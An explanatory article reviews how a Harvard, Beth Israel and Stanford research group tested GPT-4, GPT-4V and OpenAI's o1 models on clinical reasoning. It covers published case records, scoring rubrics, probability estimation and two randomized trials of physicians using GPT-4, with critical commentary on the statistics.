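# How a Harvard and Beth Israel Team Tested AI on Clinical Reasoning, from GPT-4 to the 2026 Science Paper on OpenAI's o1

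## Who are the researchers, and how do they measure clinical reasoning?

Clinical reasoning is the thinking a doctor uses to get from a patient's complaint to a diagnosis and then to a plan. Since 2023, a group of physicians and data scientists, most of them in Boston and at Stanford University, has tested how well large language models (LLMs) do this. LLMs are AI systems trained on text that answer written prompts in writing. The group has mostly used models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its best-known result appeared in the journal Science on 30 April 2026. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) reported that OpenAI's o1 models had outperformed physicians across six experiments, one of which used real emergency department cases. How much that comparison shows depends on how the team scored reasoning, and some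 of its methods date back to 1959.

### The team

Much of the work comes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston teaching hospital of Harvard Medical School. Adam Rodman, an internist there, directs the AI program at the hospital's Shapiro Center for Education and Research and leads the medical school's task force on bringing AI into the curriculum, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*. Zahir Kanjee, also an internist at the hospital, was first author of the group's 2023 test of GPT-4, and he and Rodman have graded many of the models' answers since. Peter Brodeur, a clinical fellow, shares first authorship of the Science paper with Thomas Buckley, a PhD student at Harvard Medical School. Buckley and Arjun Manrai are both in the school's department of biomedical informatics. Manrai, Rodman and Jonathan Chen of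 Stanford are senior authors of the paper. Ethan Goh, also at Stanford, was first author of two trials that gave GPT-4 to physicians and measured whether it helped them.

The first preprint, in December 2024, had 18 authors, and the Science paper has 25. Several of them ran the earlier studies whose cases and physician answers the paper reuses. Daniel Morgan of the University of Maryland, for instance, led a 2021 survey of how well practitioners estimate the probability of disease. Eric Horvitz works for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and Rodman is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, an OpenAI competitor. The authors list the National Institutes of Health, two foundations, Harvard and Stanford as funders, but not OpenAI.

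### Diagnosis and management

Most of the tests require a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's illness, usually ranked by likelihood. For a patient with a hot, swollen hand, the list might start with an ordinary skin infection and go on to rarer infections caught from animals. Doctors use a list because the early evidence is rarely enough to identify the illness, and they reorder it as results come in.

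Management reasoning means deciding what to do next for the same patient, such as whether to order a scan or wait, which antibiotic to give, or how to open a conversation about end-of-life care. Brodeur told Harvard Magazine that this is likely the more complex task, because it depends on context and subjective factors as well as the objective features of the case.

Management reasoning is also harder to grade than diagnosis. A biopsy or a culture can often confirm what a patient had, but no comparable test exists for what the doctor should have done, and two good doctors may disagree. For its management cases, the team used a rubric, a list of points that earn credit, which 25 physician experts had helped develop for an earlier study. In the first preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) conceded that the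 measurement of management reasoning "is in its infancy" and that this kind of grading takes too much labour for rapid testing.

### Why hard written cases became the standard

In 1959 Robert Ledley, a pioneer of medical computing, and Lee Lusted, a radiologist, published a paper in Science on how physicians reason. They drew on symbolic logic to narrow down which diseases fit the findings, probability to rank the ones that remain, and value theory to help choose a treatment while the diagnosis is still uncertain. A later commentary, *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, ranks their paper as the most important in the field before 1960. Brodeur and colleagues credit the 1959 paper with the idea that one should judge a diagnostic machine by giving it complex cases to solve.

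One reason to give a computer the whole case at once was practical. According to the commentary, computers of that period ran only in batches, so nobody could build a program that asked a question, took the reply and asked another. A finished case record suits such a machine well because it provides all the information at the start and has a known answer to check at the end.

The New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) already had a large stock of suitable cases. In 1923 the physician Richard Cabot began publishing the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, also known as clinicopathological conferences (CPCs). *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. The hospital gives a prepared account of a real case to an expert who typically had no part in the patient's care. The expert reasons towards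 a differential diagnosis, first aloud before an audience and later in writing. The published case reveals the final diagnosis and the tests that the patient's doctors ran only after the expert's reasoning.

Developers of diagnostic software repeatedly tested their programs on CPCs. The makers of INTERNIST-I, an expert system (a program that applies medical knowledge specialists have written into it), did so in 1982, and developers of commercial diagnosis programs followed. The cases appealed to them because they are hard even for specialists, each comes with an answer, and a wrong guess harms nobody.

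Buckley and colleagues, who collected 7,102 CPCs, warn that these cases are teaching material, dense with information and weighted towards rare diseases and unusual presentations of common ones. A high score can therefore overstate how well a system would do with an ordinary patient. The answers are also published, so a model may have been trained on some of them. The researchers ran the emergency department experiment partly to test the model on less tidy cases. Brodeur told Digital Health Insights that they wanted to know how it "performed with the randomness of the real world."

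### Exam questions and physician baselines

Researchers had usually tested LLMs on multiple-choice questions like those in medical students' exams, which are simpler than CPCs. Brodeur and colleagues gave several reasons in the preprint for distrusting these questions. Models already scored so high that the exams left little room to measure improvement. Other researchers had found signs that models exploit the wording of such questions, which would let them score well without being good at medicine. And nobody had shown clearly how exam scores relate to performance with patients. One could add that a list of options makes diagnosis easier, since the hardest step with a rare disease is often to think of it at all. The team still uses the format for some tests. Three of the ten tasks that Buckley and colleagues built in 2025, mostly from the CPCs, are multiple-choice, and two of those three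 are about images.

The team also insists on a physician baseline, meaning scores from doctors on the same task. Brodeur and colleagues observe that most studies of LLMs in diagnosis and management have lacked one. They think this was excusable when the models clearly performed poorly, but no longer is. They also complain that recent studies have kept to narrow diagnostic tasks or to tidy, constrained cases, citing a 2025 article in the journal NEJM AI by Rodman and Manrai with Laura Zwaan and Andrew Olson.

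A program's score on the CPCs is hard to judge without a baseline. In an earlier study that Buckley and colleagues cite, 20 internists with unrestricted electronic search managed 45%. Without that figure, a program that named the right disease somewhere in its top ten for half of the cases would look mediocre.

For the written cases, the team mostly used historical controls, comparison groups whose answers had been collected in an earlier study. Most of the "hundreds of physicians" mentioned in the Science paper's abstract come from Morgan's 2021 survey. That survey had 553 respondents, 61 of them nurse practitioners or physician assistants, and it is relevant to only one of the six experiments, the one about estimating probabilities. In the emergency department experiment, two physicians answered the same new cases as the models.

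### Turning answers into scores

The team grades a differential diagnosis with the Bond score, which runs from 0 to 5. A 5 means the list contains the exact diagnosis, and a 0 means nothing on it comes close. The team usually counts a 4 or a 5 as a success, because the list then includes the exact diagnosis or a very close one. The score is named after Bond, whose 2012 review with Schwartz, Weaver and colleagues, *Differential Diagnosis Generators*, tested four diagnostic programs on 20 cases and marked each result from 1 to 5. The team's version adds a 0 and, in practice, does not use 1.

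One example in the preprint shows that a list of diagnoses can get a 5 on the Bond score without putting the correct one first. The patient had an infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. GPT-4 listed other skin infections and got a 3. The newer o1-preview listed anthrax first, tularemia second and the correct infection third, and got a 5. Brodeur and colleagues present this as a case that o1-preview diagnosed correctly, which is true by the Bond score, but a doctor who acted only on the first suggestion would have treated the patient for anthrax. For the CPCs, the team also reports how often the first suggestion was right, which is a stricter test.

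The R-IDEA score measures the quality of a written note. Medical educators developed it to give doctors in training feedback on the notes they write when admitting a patient. It awards up to 10 points across four parts: a summary that interprets the case, a differential diagnosis, an explanation of the leading diagnosis, and an explanation of the alternatives. A doctor who names a blood clot in the lung as the most likely cause but never explains why pneumonia is less likely would lose points, even if the patient did have a clot. Because the score counts only the reasoning written in the note, someone who reasons well but writes tersely will do badly. This matters when doctors are compared with an AI model that readily produces long explanations.

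All of these grades are human judgments, so the team has two physicians score each answer independently and reports how well they agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two raters who hand out the same mark nearly every time will often match by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the raters agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two raters each give the top mark to 90% of answers. By chance alone, they would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 86%, kappa is only (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.22.

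Two physicians graded the tests that o1-preview proposed to order for the CPC patients. They agreed on 86% of cases, but Brodeur and colleagues reported a kappa of only 0.28, because nearly every plan earned the top mark and matches by chance were therefore likely. On the emergency department cases, the two raters gave the same score only 54% of the time, yet kappa was 0.51, which Brodeur and colleagues call moderate. Bond scores spread over more values, so fewer matches happen by chance. The team's usual form of kappa is also weighted, so a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 5.

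### The models

Four OpenAI models recur in these studies: GPT-4, released in March 2023; GPT-4o, a successor released in May 2024; o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024; and the full o1, released that December. The team tested o1-preview on the written cases, with GPT-4 as the older model for comparison, and tested o1 and GPT-4o on the emergency department cases. Press accounts often mix up the models. Harvard Magazine, for example, reported that o1-preview was also tested on the emergency cases.

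The two o1 models are reasoning models. Any LLM generates text in small pieces, each based on the text so far. GPT-4 normally begins its answer straight away, although a user can ask it to set out the steps first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. o1-preview generates intermediate steps without being asked, which takes more computing time. On a medical case, those steps might include a possible disease and a laboratory value that rules it out. Brodeur has suggested that it is unsurprising for such a model to do well on management questions, because they involve weighing so many considerations. That seems plausible, but GPT-4 and o1-preview differ in other ways too, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the built-in reasoning.

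Both o1 models are now old. Brodeur and colleagues note that newer models, such as OpenAI's o3, had already replaced o1-preview, and they expect performance to stay the same or improve.

### The studies in order

- **2023:** Kanjee, Byron Crowe and Rodman test GPT-4 on CPCs, in JAMA.
- **2023:** Rodman, Buckley, Manrai and Morgan compare GPT-4 with clinicians at estimating the probability of disease before and after a test, in JAMA Network Open.
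- **2024:** Stephanie Cabral and colleagues use the R-IDEA score to compare GPT-4 with attending physicians (fully qualified seniors) and residents (doctors still in specialty training), in JAMA Internal Medicine.
- **2024:** Goh and colleagues publish a randomized trial of GPT-4 as an aid to physicians' diagnostic reasoning, in JAMA Network Open.
- **December 2024:** Brodeur and colleagues post the first preprint on o1-preview, which they revise in 2025.
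- **2025:** Goh and colleagues publish a second randomized trial, on management reasoning, in Nature Medicine.
- **September 2025:** Buckley and colleagues post a set of ten tests built mostly from the CPCs, along with an AI system that writes and presents its own case discussions.
- **April 2026:** Brodeur and colleagues publish the peer-reviewed paper in Science.

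## What did the team find when it tested GPT-4 alone on written cases?

By June 2023, a few months after GPT-4's release, three of the Beth Israel physicians had published a result in JAMA. Over the next year, the wider group tested the model on other written tasks, including estimates of how likely a disease is and notes that set out a doctor's reasoning. GPT-4 worked alone in all of these studies.

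### Naming the disease in 70 published cases

Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023), in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*, started with 80 CPCs published in 2021 and 2022. They dropped four that were not diagnostic puzzles and six that were too long for a single chat. They had already used seven CPCs from 2023 to develop a prompt that explained what a CPC is and asked for a differential ranked by probability. They entered each of the 70 remaining cases into a new chat, stopping just before the expert's discussion.

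The first diagnosis on GPT-4's list, which the team had chosen in advance as the main outcome, was correct in 27 of the 70 cases (39%). The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere on the list in 45 cases (64%). The lists averaged nine diagnoses, and when they included the correct one, its average position was 2.5.

Kanjee and Crowe each gave every list a Bond score, and Rodman settled their disagreements. The two agreed on 46 of the 70 lists, for a kappa of 0.57. The median score was 5 and the mean 4.2. One list got a 4, for "something very close", even though it never mentioned the bacterium *Listeria*, which had infected the patient's heart muscle. GPT-4's first suggestion was Lyme disease of the heart. Another list got a 0. The patient had a rare form of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of skin and muscle, but GPT-4 first suggested Valley fever, a fungal infection, and nothing else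 on its list was close.

No doctors took the same test. Kanjee and colleagues instead compared GPT-4 with older diagnostic software and thought it compared favourably, but the evidence for that is weak. A 2022 study had found that two such programs identified the correct diagnosis in 58% to 68% of CPCs, so GPT-4's 64% falls in the middle of the range. GPT-4's mean quality score was higher than the 3.8 that Bond's 2012 review recorded for an earlier version of one program, but the two were tested on different cases. It is probably more surprising that a general-purpose chatbot matched software built for diagnosis.

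GPT-4 could have seen the solutions to some of the cases during training, which could have raised its score. Kanjee and colleagues chose recent cases because most of the model's training data ended in September 2021, but some of the CPCs were from the first months of that year. However, the protocol also kept some important diagnostic information out of the prompts, which probably lowered the score.

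### Adding the pictures

CPCs come with scans and photographs, which the first version of GPT-4 available to the team could not use. In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4V, which accepts images. Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of a Vision-Language Model on Challenging Medical Cases*, tested it on 69 of the same CPCs, once with the text alone and once with the images added. GPT-4V included the true diagnosis in its list in 80% of cases with text alone, but only 58% with images.

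The first diagnosis hardly changed (22 correct with text, 21 with images), so the loss came from further down the list. GPT-4V began listing broad entries there, such as "metastatic cancer". Buckley and colleagues suggest that the images mostly repeated the text and diluted its important parts.

In the text-only test, 80% of lists included the right answer, up from 64% in Kanjee's study of almost the same cases, but the share with the right answer in first place fell from 39% to 32%. The model version had changed, Buckley and colleagues had left out the tables of laboratory values, and Rodman alone did the grading. It is hard to know which of these changes mattered, but together they moved the share of lists with the right answer by 16 points, which is a good reason not to rely on small differences between CPC scores from separate studies.

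The larger part of the paper used the NEJM Image Challenge, an online quiz that shows a medical image and offers five possible answers. GPT-4V got 61% of 934 questions right, compared with 49% for the people who answered on the journal's website and app. Those people were probably doctors and trainees, but nobody checked, and some may have been guessing. GPT-4V did better than they did on photographs of skin, eyes and mouths, and about as well on radiology images.

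Much of GPT-4V's success came from the captions. Human respondents did better than GPT-4V when the caption was only "What is the diagnosis?", but GPT-4V outperformed them as the captions grew longer. In one case, the text mentioned only that someone had shone ultraviolet light on a rash. GPT-4V picked the correct answer without the picture, because only one of the five options is a condition that doctors typically identify that way. But it mistook a picture of a sunken breastbone, which 79% of respondents recognized, for the opposite deformity, a protruding one.

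Buckley and colleagues later retitled the paper *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* and added a test of misleading text. They took 348 images that a newer version of GPT-4V had diagnosed correctly without captions, then told the model that an "esteemed colleague" suspected something else. The model accepted each of four wrong suggestions for a chest X-ray of a man hurt in a road accident, but rejected all four for an image of a patch of pigmented skin.

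### Writing out the reasoning

Rare diseases are a small part of most doctors' work, Rodman said in Healio's *Q&A* (2024). He described the daily job as sorting through conflicting information and weighing dangerous possibilities, such as a heart attack, against common ones, such as acid reflux. The group tried to get closer to that daily work in its next test.

*Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (Cabral et al., 2024) used 20 cases from NEJM Healer, a set of virtual patient encounters designed to assess clinical reasoning. The patients had everyday complaints such as headache, cough and chest pain, according to MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test*. *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (Mitchell, 2024) describes the four successive stages of each case: the complaint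 and vital signs, further questions about symptoms, the physical examination, and test results. At every stage, participants had to write a differential diagnosis and justify it.

The 21 attendings and 18 residents each worked through one randomly assigned case. GPT-4 worked through all 20 cases, in August 2023 according to HealthDay's *ChatGPT Capable of Clinical Reasoning* (2024). The graders did not know whether a doctor or the model had written each answer.

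| | GPT-4 | Attendings | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median R-IDEA score, out of 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Middle half of scores | 9–10 | 6–10 | 4–9 |
| Estimated probability of scoring 8 or more | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 95% confidence interval for that probability | 0.98–1 | 0.51–1 | 0.23–0.90 |
| Responses with incorrect reasoning | 13.8% | 12.5% | 2.8% |

GPT-4 wrote the best notes by this measure, and Rodman told Healio that its lead over both groups was significant. The physicians' intervals are very wide, as expected with so few doctors doing one case each. GPT-4's median was already the maximum, so a better model could hardly score higher on this scale.

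The hospital's announcement correctly stressed that GPT-4 was wrong significantly more often than residents. But GPT-4's error rate of 13.8% (bottom row) represents 11 of its 80 responses, and the gap between it and the attendings is about one response. Rodman described all the model's errors as minor, some so minor that pointing them out would look like nitpicking. It is unclear why the residents, the least experienced doctors, made the fewest errors. Perhaps they wrote less and so had fewer chances to be wrong.

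The length of GPT-4's answers may also have raised its scores. Daniel Restrepo, a co-author of the study, said in Mass General Brigham's *Research Spotlight* that the R-IDEA score rewarded verbosity and that GPT-4 "simply wrote more". He added that experts in clinical reasoning tend to record fewer but more telling details. Rodman found the model's answers a bit unfocused and sometimes too general.

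On the other measures, GPT-4, attendings and residents did about equally well. They ranked the correct diagnosis similarly high and included similar shares of the cannot-miss diagnoses, conditions so dangerous that a doctor must consider them even when they are unlikely. According to Mass General Brigham, GPT-4 suggested the correct diagnosis about 40% of the time and had it on its initial list 67% of the time. GPT-4's explanations were fuller than the doctors', but it was no better at finding the disease. These results came from teaching cases, which Rodman pointed out contain red herrings but are still "highly curated", unlike the notes in a patient's chart.

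### Estimating the probability of disease

A differential ranks diseases, but a doctor deciding whether to order a test or start treatment also needs some idea of how likely each one is. A survey of US practitioners, *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021), included this question. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000. A test for it has a sensitivity of 100%, so it detects everyone who has the disease, and a specificity of 95%, so 5% of healthy people test positive. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease?

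Bayes' rule gives the answer. Write $p$ for the probability before the test:

$$P(\text{disease} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

$$= \frac{1 \times 0.001}{1 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.02$$

Among 1,000 people, the test will flag the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so a person with a positive result has roughly a 2% chance of being ill. The median answer in the survey was 95%.

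The same calculation is easier with odds. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 1/0.05 = 20. Multiplying the odds before the test (1 to 999) by 20 gives the odds after it (20 to 999), again a probability of about 2%. A positive result is strong evidence, but the disease was so unlikely before the test that it remains unlikely.

Morgan and colleagues put this question, along with four short clinical scenarios, to 553 practitioners between June 2018 and November 2019. The respondents estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel took the reference answers from published research. The practitioners' estimates were typically two to ten times too high. Their median estimate for breast cancer in a 45-year-old woman without symptoms or special risk factors was 5%,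 but the evidence supports 0.2% to 0.3%. After a positive mammogram they said 50%, but the evidence supports 3% to 9%. After a negative one, they typically did not lower their estimate.

These errors could affect treatment. In the pneumonia scenario, 72.5% of respondents would have given antibiotics even after a negative chest X-ray.

In October 2023 Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, gave GPT-4 the same five cases. LLMs can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they ran each case 100 times and compared the spread of answers with the survey's. These are the medians, in per cent:

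| Case | Stage | Evidence | Clinicians | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Before test | 25–42 | 80 | 72 |
| | After positive | 46–65 | 95 | 95 |
| | After negative | 10–19 | 50 | 25 |
| Breast cancer | Before test | 0.2–0.3 | 5 | 1 |
| | After positive | 3–9 | 50 | 8 |
| | After negative | under 0.05 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Cardiac ischemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | Before test | 1–4 | 10 | 3 |
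| | After positive | 2–11 | 70 | 69 |
| | After negative | 0.4–3 | 5 | 5 |
| Urinary tract infection | Before test | 0–1 | 20 | 26 |
| | After positive | 0–8 | 80 | 90 |
| | After negative | 0–0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| Hypothetical disease | After positive | 2 | 95 | 2 |
| | After negative | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Rodman and colleagues measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average distance between the answers and the reference value. By that measure, GPT-4 was more accurate than the clinicians in every case, both before a test and after a negative result. After a positive result, it was better in two cases, about the same in two and worse in one.

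Part of this advantage comes from GPT-4's consistency. In the urinary case, its median estimate before the test (26%) was further from the truth than the clinicians' (20%), but its mean error was smaller because its 100 answers clustered together while some clinicians were very far off. Running one model a hundred times is a bit like asking one doctor the same question a hundred times, and it isn't clear that those answers should be compared with answers from 553 different people.

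I think the heart case is the most revealing in the table, because GPT-4 solved the hypothetical question almost perfectly and so had evidently learned Bayes' rule.

GPT-4 did not apply the rule to the patient. Its estimate before the stress test was 3%. The test has a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 2.7, so a positive result should have raised the estimate to between 6% and 8%. GPT-4 raised it to 69%, which would require a likelihood ratio of about 70. The clinicians' median estimate rose from 10% to 70%, which implies a ratio of about 21. GPT-4 therefore overweighted the positive result even more than the clinicians did, and its final estimate was close to theirs only because it had started lower.

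The wording of the urinary case misled GPT-4. The patient was a 65-year-old man with foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating. Bacteria in the urine without symptoms do not count as an infection, but the question referred to an infection. Some clinicians noticed this, while GPT-4 seems to have accepted the premise. Rodman and colleagues could not explain why the model generally did worse after positive test results. They noted that they had used only a simple prompt and simple cases.

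### What the o1-preview study reused

Brodeur and colleagues reused most of this material to test o1-preview. They included Kanjee's 70 CPCs in a larger set of 143, adapted the same prompt, and compared o1-preview with GPT-4's earlier Bond scores. Kanjee's 64% counts only lists with the exact diagnosis, but Brodeur and colleagues also accepted a very close one, which raised GPT-4's result on the same 70 answers to 72.9%.

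The team used the 20 Healer cases, adapted versions of the prompts, the R-IDEA scale, the list of cannot-miss diagnoses and the earlier scores from Cabral's study. They counted 47 perfect 10s for GPT-4, 28 for attendings and 16 for residents. They report 80 responses for each group, but 18 residents answering four stages each could have produced only 72. The 312 scores in their figure are also consistent with 72 resident responses.

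The probability test needed the least adaptation. Brodeur and colleagues ran o1-preview 100 times on each of Morgan's five cases, as Rodman had done with GPT-4, and compared its estimates with those of the same 553 practitioners. They call that sample nationally representative, which overstates its breadth. Morgan and colleagues recruited in seven states and the District of Columbia, through group practices and residency programmes, and 290 of the respondents were still residents.

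## Did physicians do better when they could use GPT-4?

GPT-4 did well alone, but a doctor who consults it still has to read the answer and decide what to believe. The Boston and Stanford researchers ran two trials to test whether doctors reason better with the model. Both trials began in late November 2023 and randomly gave some physicians access to GPT-4. Access made little difference to physicians' scores in the first trial, on diagnosis, but raised them modestly in the second, on management.

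### The Landmark cases

The diagnostic cases come from *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, which Berner, Webster and colleagues published in 1994. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases, all involving actual patients, to test four commercial programs. The share of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71%, depending on the program. The programs missed more than half of the diagnoses that the experts considered reasonable, but each added about two per case that the experts found relevant and had not thought of. Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs suited physicians who could pick out the useful suggestions and ignore the rest.

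The owners of the cases have never released the full set, so that researchers can keep using it as a test. Unreleased cases are valuable for testing LLMs, which may have seen the published CPCs during training. The supplement to the 2024 trial does include one example case with its questions and rubric.

That trial was Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Four of its physician authors each read at least 50 of the 105 cases and proposed at least ten. They wanted a broad range of illnesses and avoided very rare diseases and cases with few plausible diagnoses. They settled on six cases, the most that anyone in the pilot tests had finished in an hour. They also updated the laboratory values and replaced phrases that would give the answer away, changing "livedo reticularis", for example, to a purple, red, lacy rash.

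### The diagnostic trial

The 50 participants were 26 attendings and 24 residents, nearly all in internal medicine. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus as well as their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The other half had only the usual resources. Everyone had an hour to complete as many of the six cases as they could do well.

For each case, participants filled in a grid with their three leading diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two graders, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored it with a rubric:

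- Each plausible diagnosis earned up to 1 point.
- The supporting findings for each diagnosis earned up to 2 points, and so did the opposing findings.
- The final diagnosis earned 2 points if it was the best answer, or 1 if it was plausible or not specific enough.
- Next steps earned 2 points if completely correct and 1 if partly correct.

The findings for and against three diagnoses were therefore worth up to 12 points, and the final diagnosis only 2. The paper's percentages fit a total of 19 points per case. If that is the total, the score mostly measures how well someone argues for and against a diagnosis, and a doctor could name the right disease and still score poorly.

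The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a gap of about half a point out of 19. After adjusting for differences between participants and cases, Goh and colleagues estimated the benefit at 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). They designed the trial to detect a difference of 8 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The odds of at least a partly correct final diagnosis were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, but the confidence interval (0.9 to 4.0) is also consistent with no effect. Physicians with GPT-4 spent about 82 seconds less on each case, though this difference could be due to chance.

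GPT-4 did surprisingly well without a physician. The researchers gave it each case three times, using a prompt they had refined beforehand, and its median score was 92%, compared with 76% for physicians who could use it. GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 points higher than physicians without it, though the interval was wide (2 to 30 points) because there were so few answers.

### The Grey Matters cases

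The second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025), required cases without a single right answer. The team adapted five from Grey Matters, a series on the American College of Physicians podcast Core IM. A panel of generalists and specialists, including Rodman and Kanjee, had built the originals from real patient encounters to explore how doctors decide when the right choice is unclear. Because the team adapted the cases for the trial, neither GPT-4 nor the participants could have seen these versions before.

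A separate panel of five experts developed the rubric for each case: a member of the study team, two generalists and two specialists in the relevant field. The five panels make up the 25 experts whom Brodeur and colleagues later mentioned. They used a modified Delphi process, in which experts revise their proposals over several rounds to approach agreement. The panels gave points for every answer they considered reasonable, and the researchers then tested the rubrics on two pilot groups. A score of 40% means that an answer earned 40% of the available points, so it shouldn't be read as a failing grade.

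Goh and colleagues print one of the cases in full in their supplement. A 72-year-old woman with diabetes and high blood pressure has an emergency gallbladder operation, and the heart monitor then picks up short runs of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can cause strokes. Three days later she has an episode that lasts two hours. Physicians must decide whether she should take a blood thinner. Recommending one earns 2 of the case's 23 points. Mentioning her preferences earns another 2, as does using a standard stroke-risk score, and mentioning further factors earns up to 3. The remaining points are for early tests, the choice of drug, and decisions about heart monitoring at home.

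One physician scored 21 with long answers that covered the patient's bleeding risk and whether she could afford the blood thinner and get to follow-up appointments. Another scored 8 with a few short lines and decided against the drug.

GPT-4's answer to the same case was mixed. It was instructed to answer yes-or-no questions directly. On the blood thinner, however, it wrote that a definitive recommendation was difficult without more information about the patient, although the case includes her age, diabetes and high blood pressure. It also based its choice of drug partly on her "CKD stage II", a mild form of kidney disease that the case never mentions. The rubric had no penalty for wrong statements, so this error did not lower GPT-4's score.

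### The management trial

The 92 participants, 67 attendings and 25 residents, took part between 30 November 2023 and 21 April 2024. Again, half could use GPT-4, and everyone had an hour. They received each case in sections and could not change earlier answers after learning more. In the supplement's example, GPT-4 seems to have received the whole case and all the questions at once, which may have given it a small advantage.

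The table sets the results beside those of the first trial. Typical scores are medians for diagnosis and means for management.

| | Diagnosis | Management |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without GPT-4 | 74% | 35.7% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |
| Estimated benefit of access, in points (95% interval) | 2 (−4 to 8) | 6.5 (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Estimated lead of GPT-4 alone over physicians without it | 16 (2 to 30) | 7.3 (−0.7 to 15.4) |
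| Estimated change in time per case with access | 82 seconds less | 119 seconds more |

The benefit of access to GPT-4 in the management trial is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians without access by a slightly larger margin, but the confidence interval for that difference just includes zero because GPT-4 alone gave only 25 answers, five for each case.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues conceded in a 2024 preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, that physicians with GPT-4 might have scored better merely by writing more. When the team adjusted for answer length in the published paper, the benefit fell to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7).

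The evidence is thin for the claim that physicians with AI "made safer decisions", which appears in the subtitle of the hospital's announcement, *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025). One reviewer, Rodman, rated the answers for possible harm without knowing which group they came from. Mild-to-moderate harm was somewhat less common with GPT-4 (4.0% of responses against 5.3%, according to the paper), but severe harm was about equally common (7.7% against 7.5%). Goh and colleagues describe little or no difference in harm.

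### Did access really help more with management?

It is tempting to conclude that GPT-4 helps doctors to manage patients but not to diagnose them. The two estimates are less different than they look, however. They are 4.5 points apart, and the confidence intervals imply standard errors of about 3.1 and 1.9. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{3.1^2 + 1.9^2} \approx 3.6$$

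which gives a 95% interval of roughly −2.6 to 11.6. Chance alone could therefore account for the contrast. The comparison is also rough, since a point on one rubric is not equivalent to a point on the other.

The management trial also included some diagnostic questions, such as what an unexpected lump in the lung might be. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 12.1 points higher (3.1 to 21.0) on these, a larger gain than the 6.1 points on management questions. This suggests that doctors can use GPT-4's help with diagnosis.

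The comparison between physicians using GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone is more puzzling. In the management trial, physicians with access matched the model. In the diagnostic trial, they scored only about 2 points higher than physicians without access, while GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* lists the task, the available information, the scoring and how people interacted with the model as possible reasons for the different results.

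The answer format may partly explain the difference, though neither trial tested this. The diagnostic grid had room for only three diagnoses, so a physician who adopted one of GPT-4's suggestions might have to give up one of their own. In the management cases, a physician could usually add GPT-4's suggestions to the answer, and a bad one didn't lower the score.

### Did the physicians prompt GPT-4 badly?

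Goh and colleagues suggested that prompting could explain the gap in the diagnostic trial. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, while the physicians had no training in prompting, and 29 of the 50 had never used an LLM or used one less than once a month. Regular users gained more than the others (5 points against −0.5), as we would expect if inexperience were the problem, but both confidence intervals are wide and include zero. Even the regular users had a median score of only 79%.

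About a year later, *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* (Siden, Kerman and colleagues, 2025) examined the chat logs from both trials. Some physicians had pasted in the whole case, some had pasted parts of it or written a summary, and others had typed short queries as if into a search engine. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores in either trial, though the researchers had expected physicians who gave GPT-4 more of the case to score higher.

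Physicians who pasted in the whole case gave GPT-4 the same facts as the researchers did, but did no better than those who typed short queries. This is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of the prompting explanation. But physicians chose their own approach, and may have pasted whole cases when they were stuck. Siden and colleagues also could not reliably classify what the physicians had asked GPT-4 to do with the case, so better instructions might still have helped.

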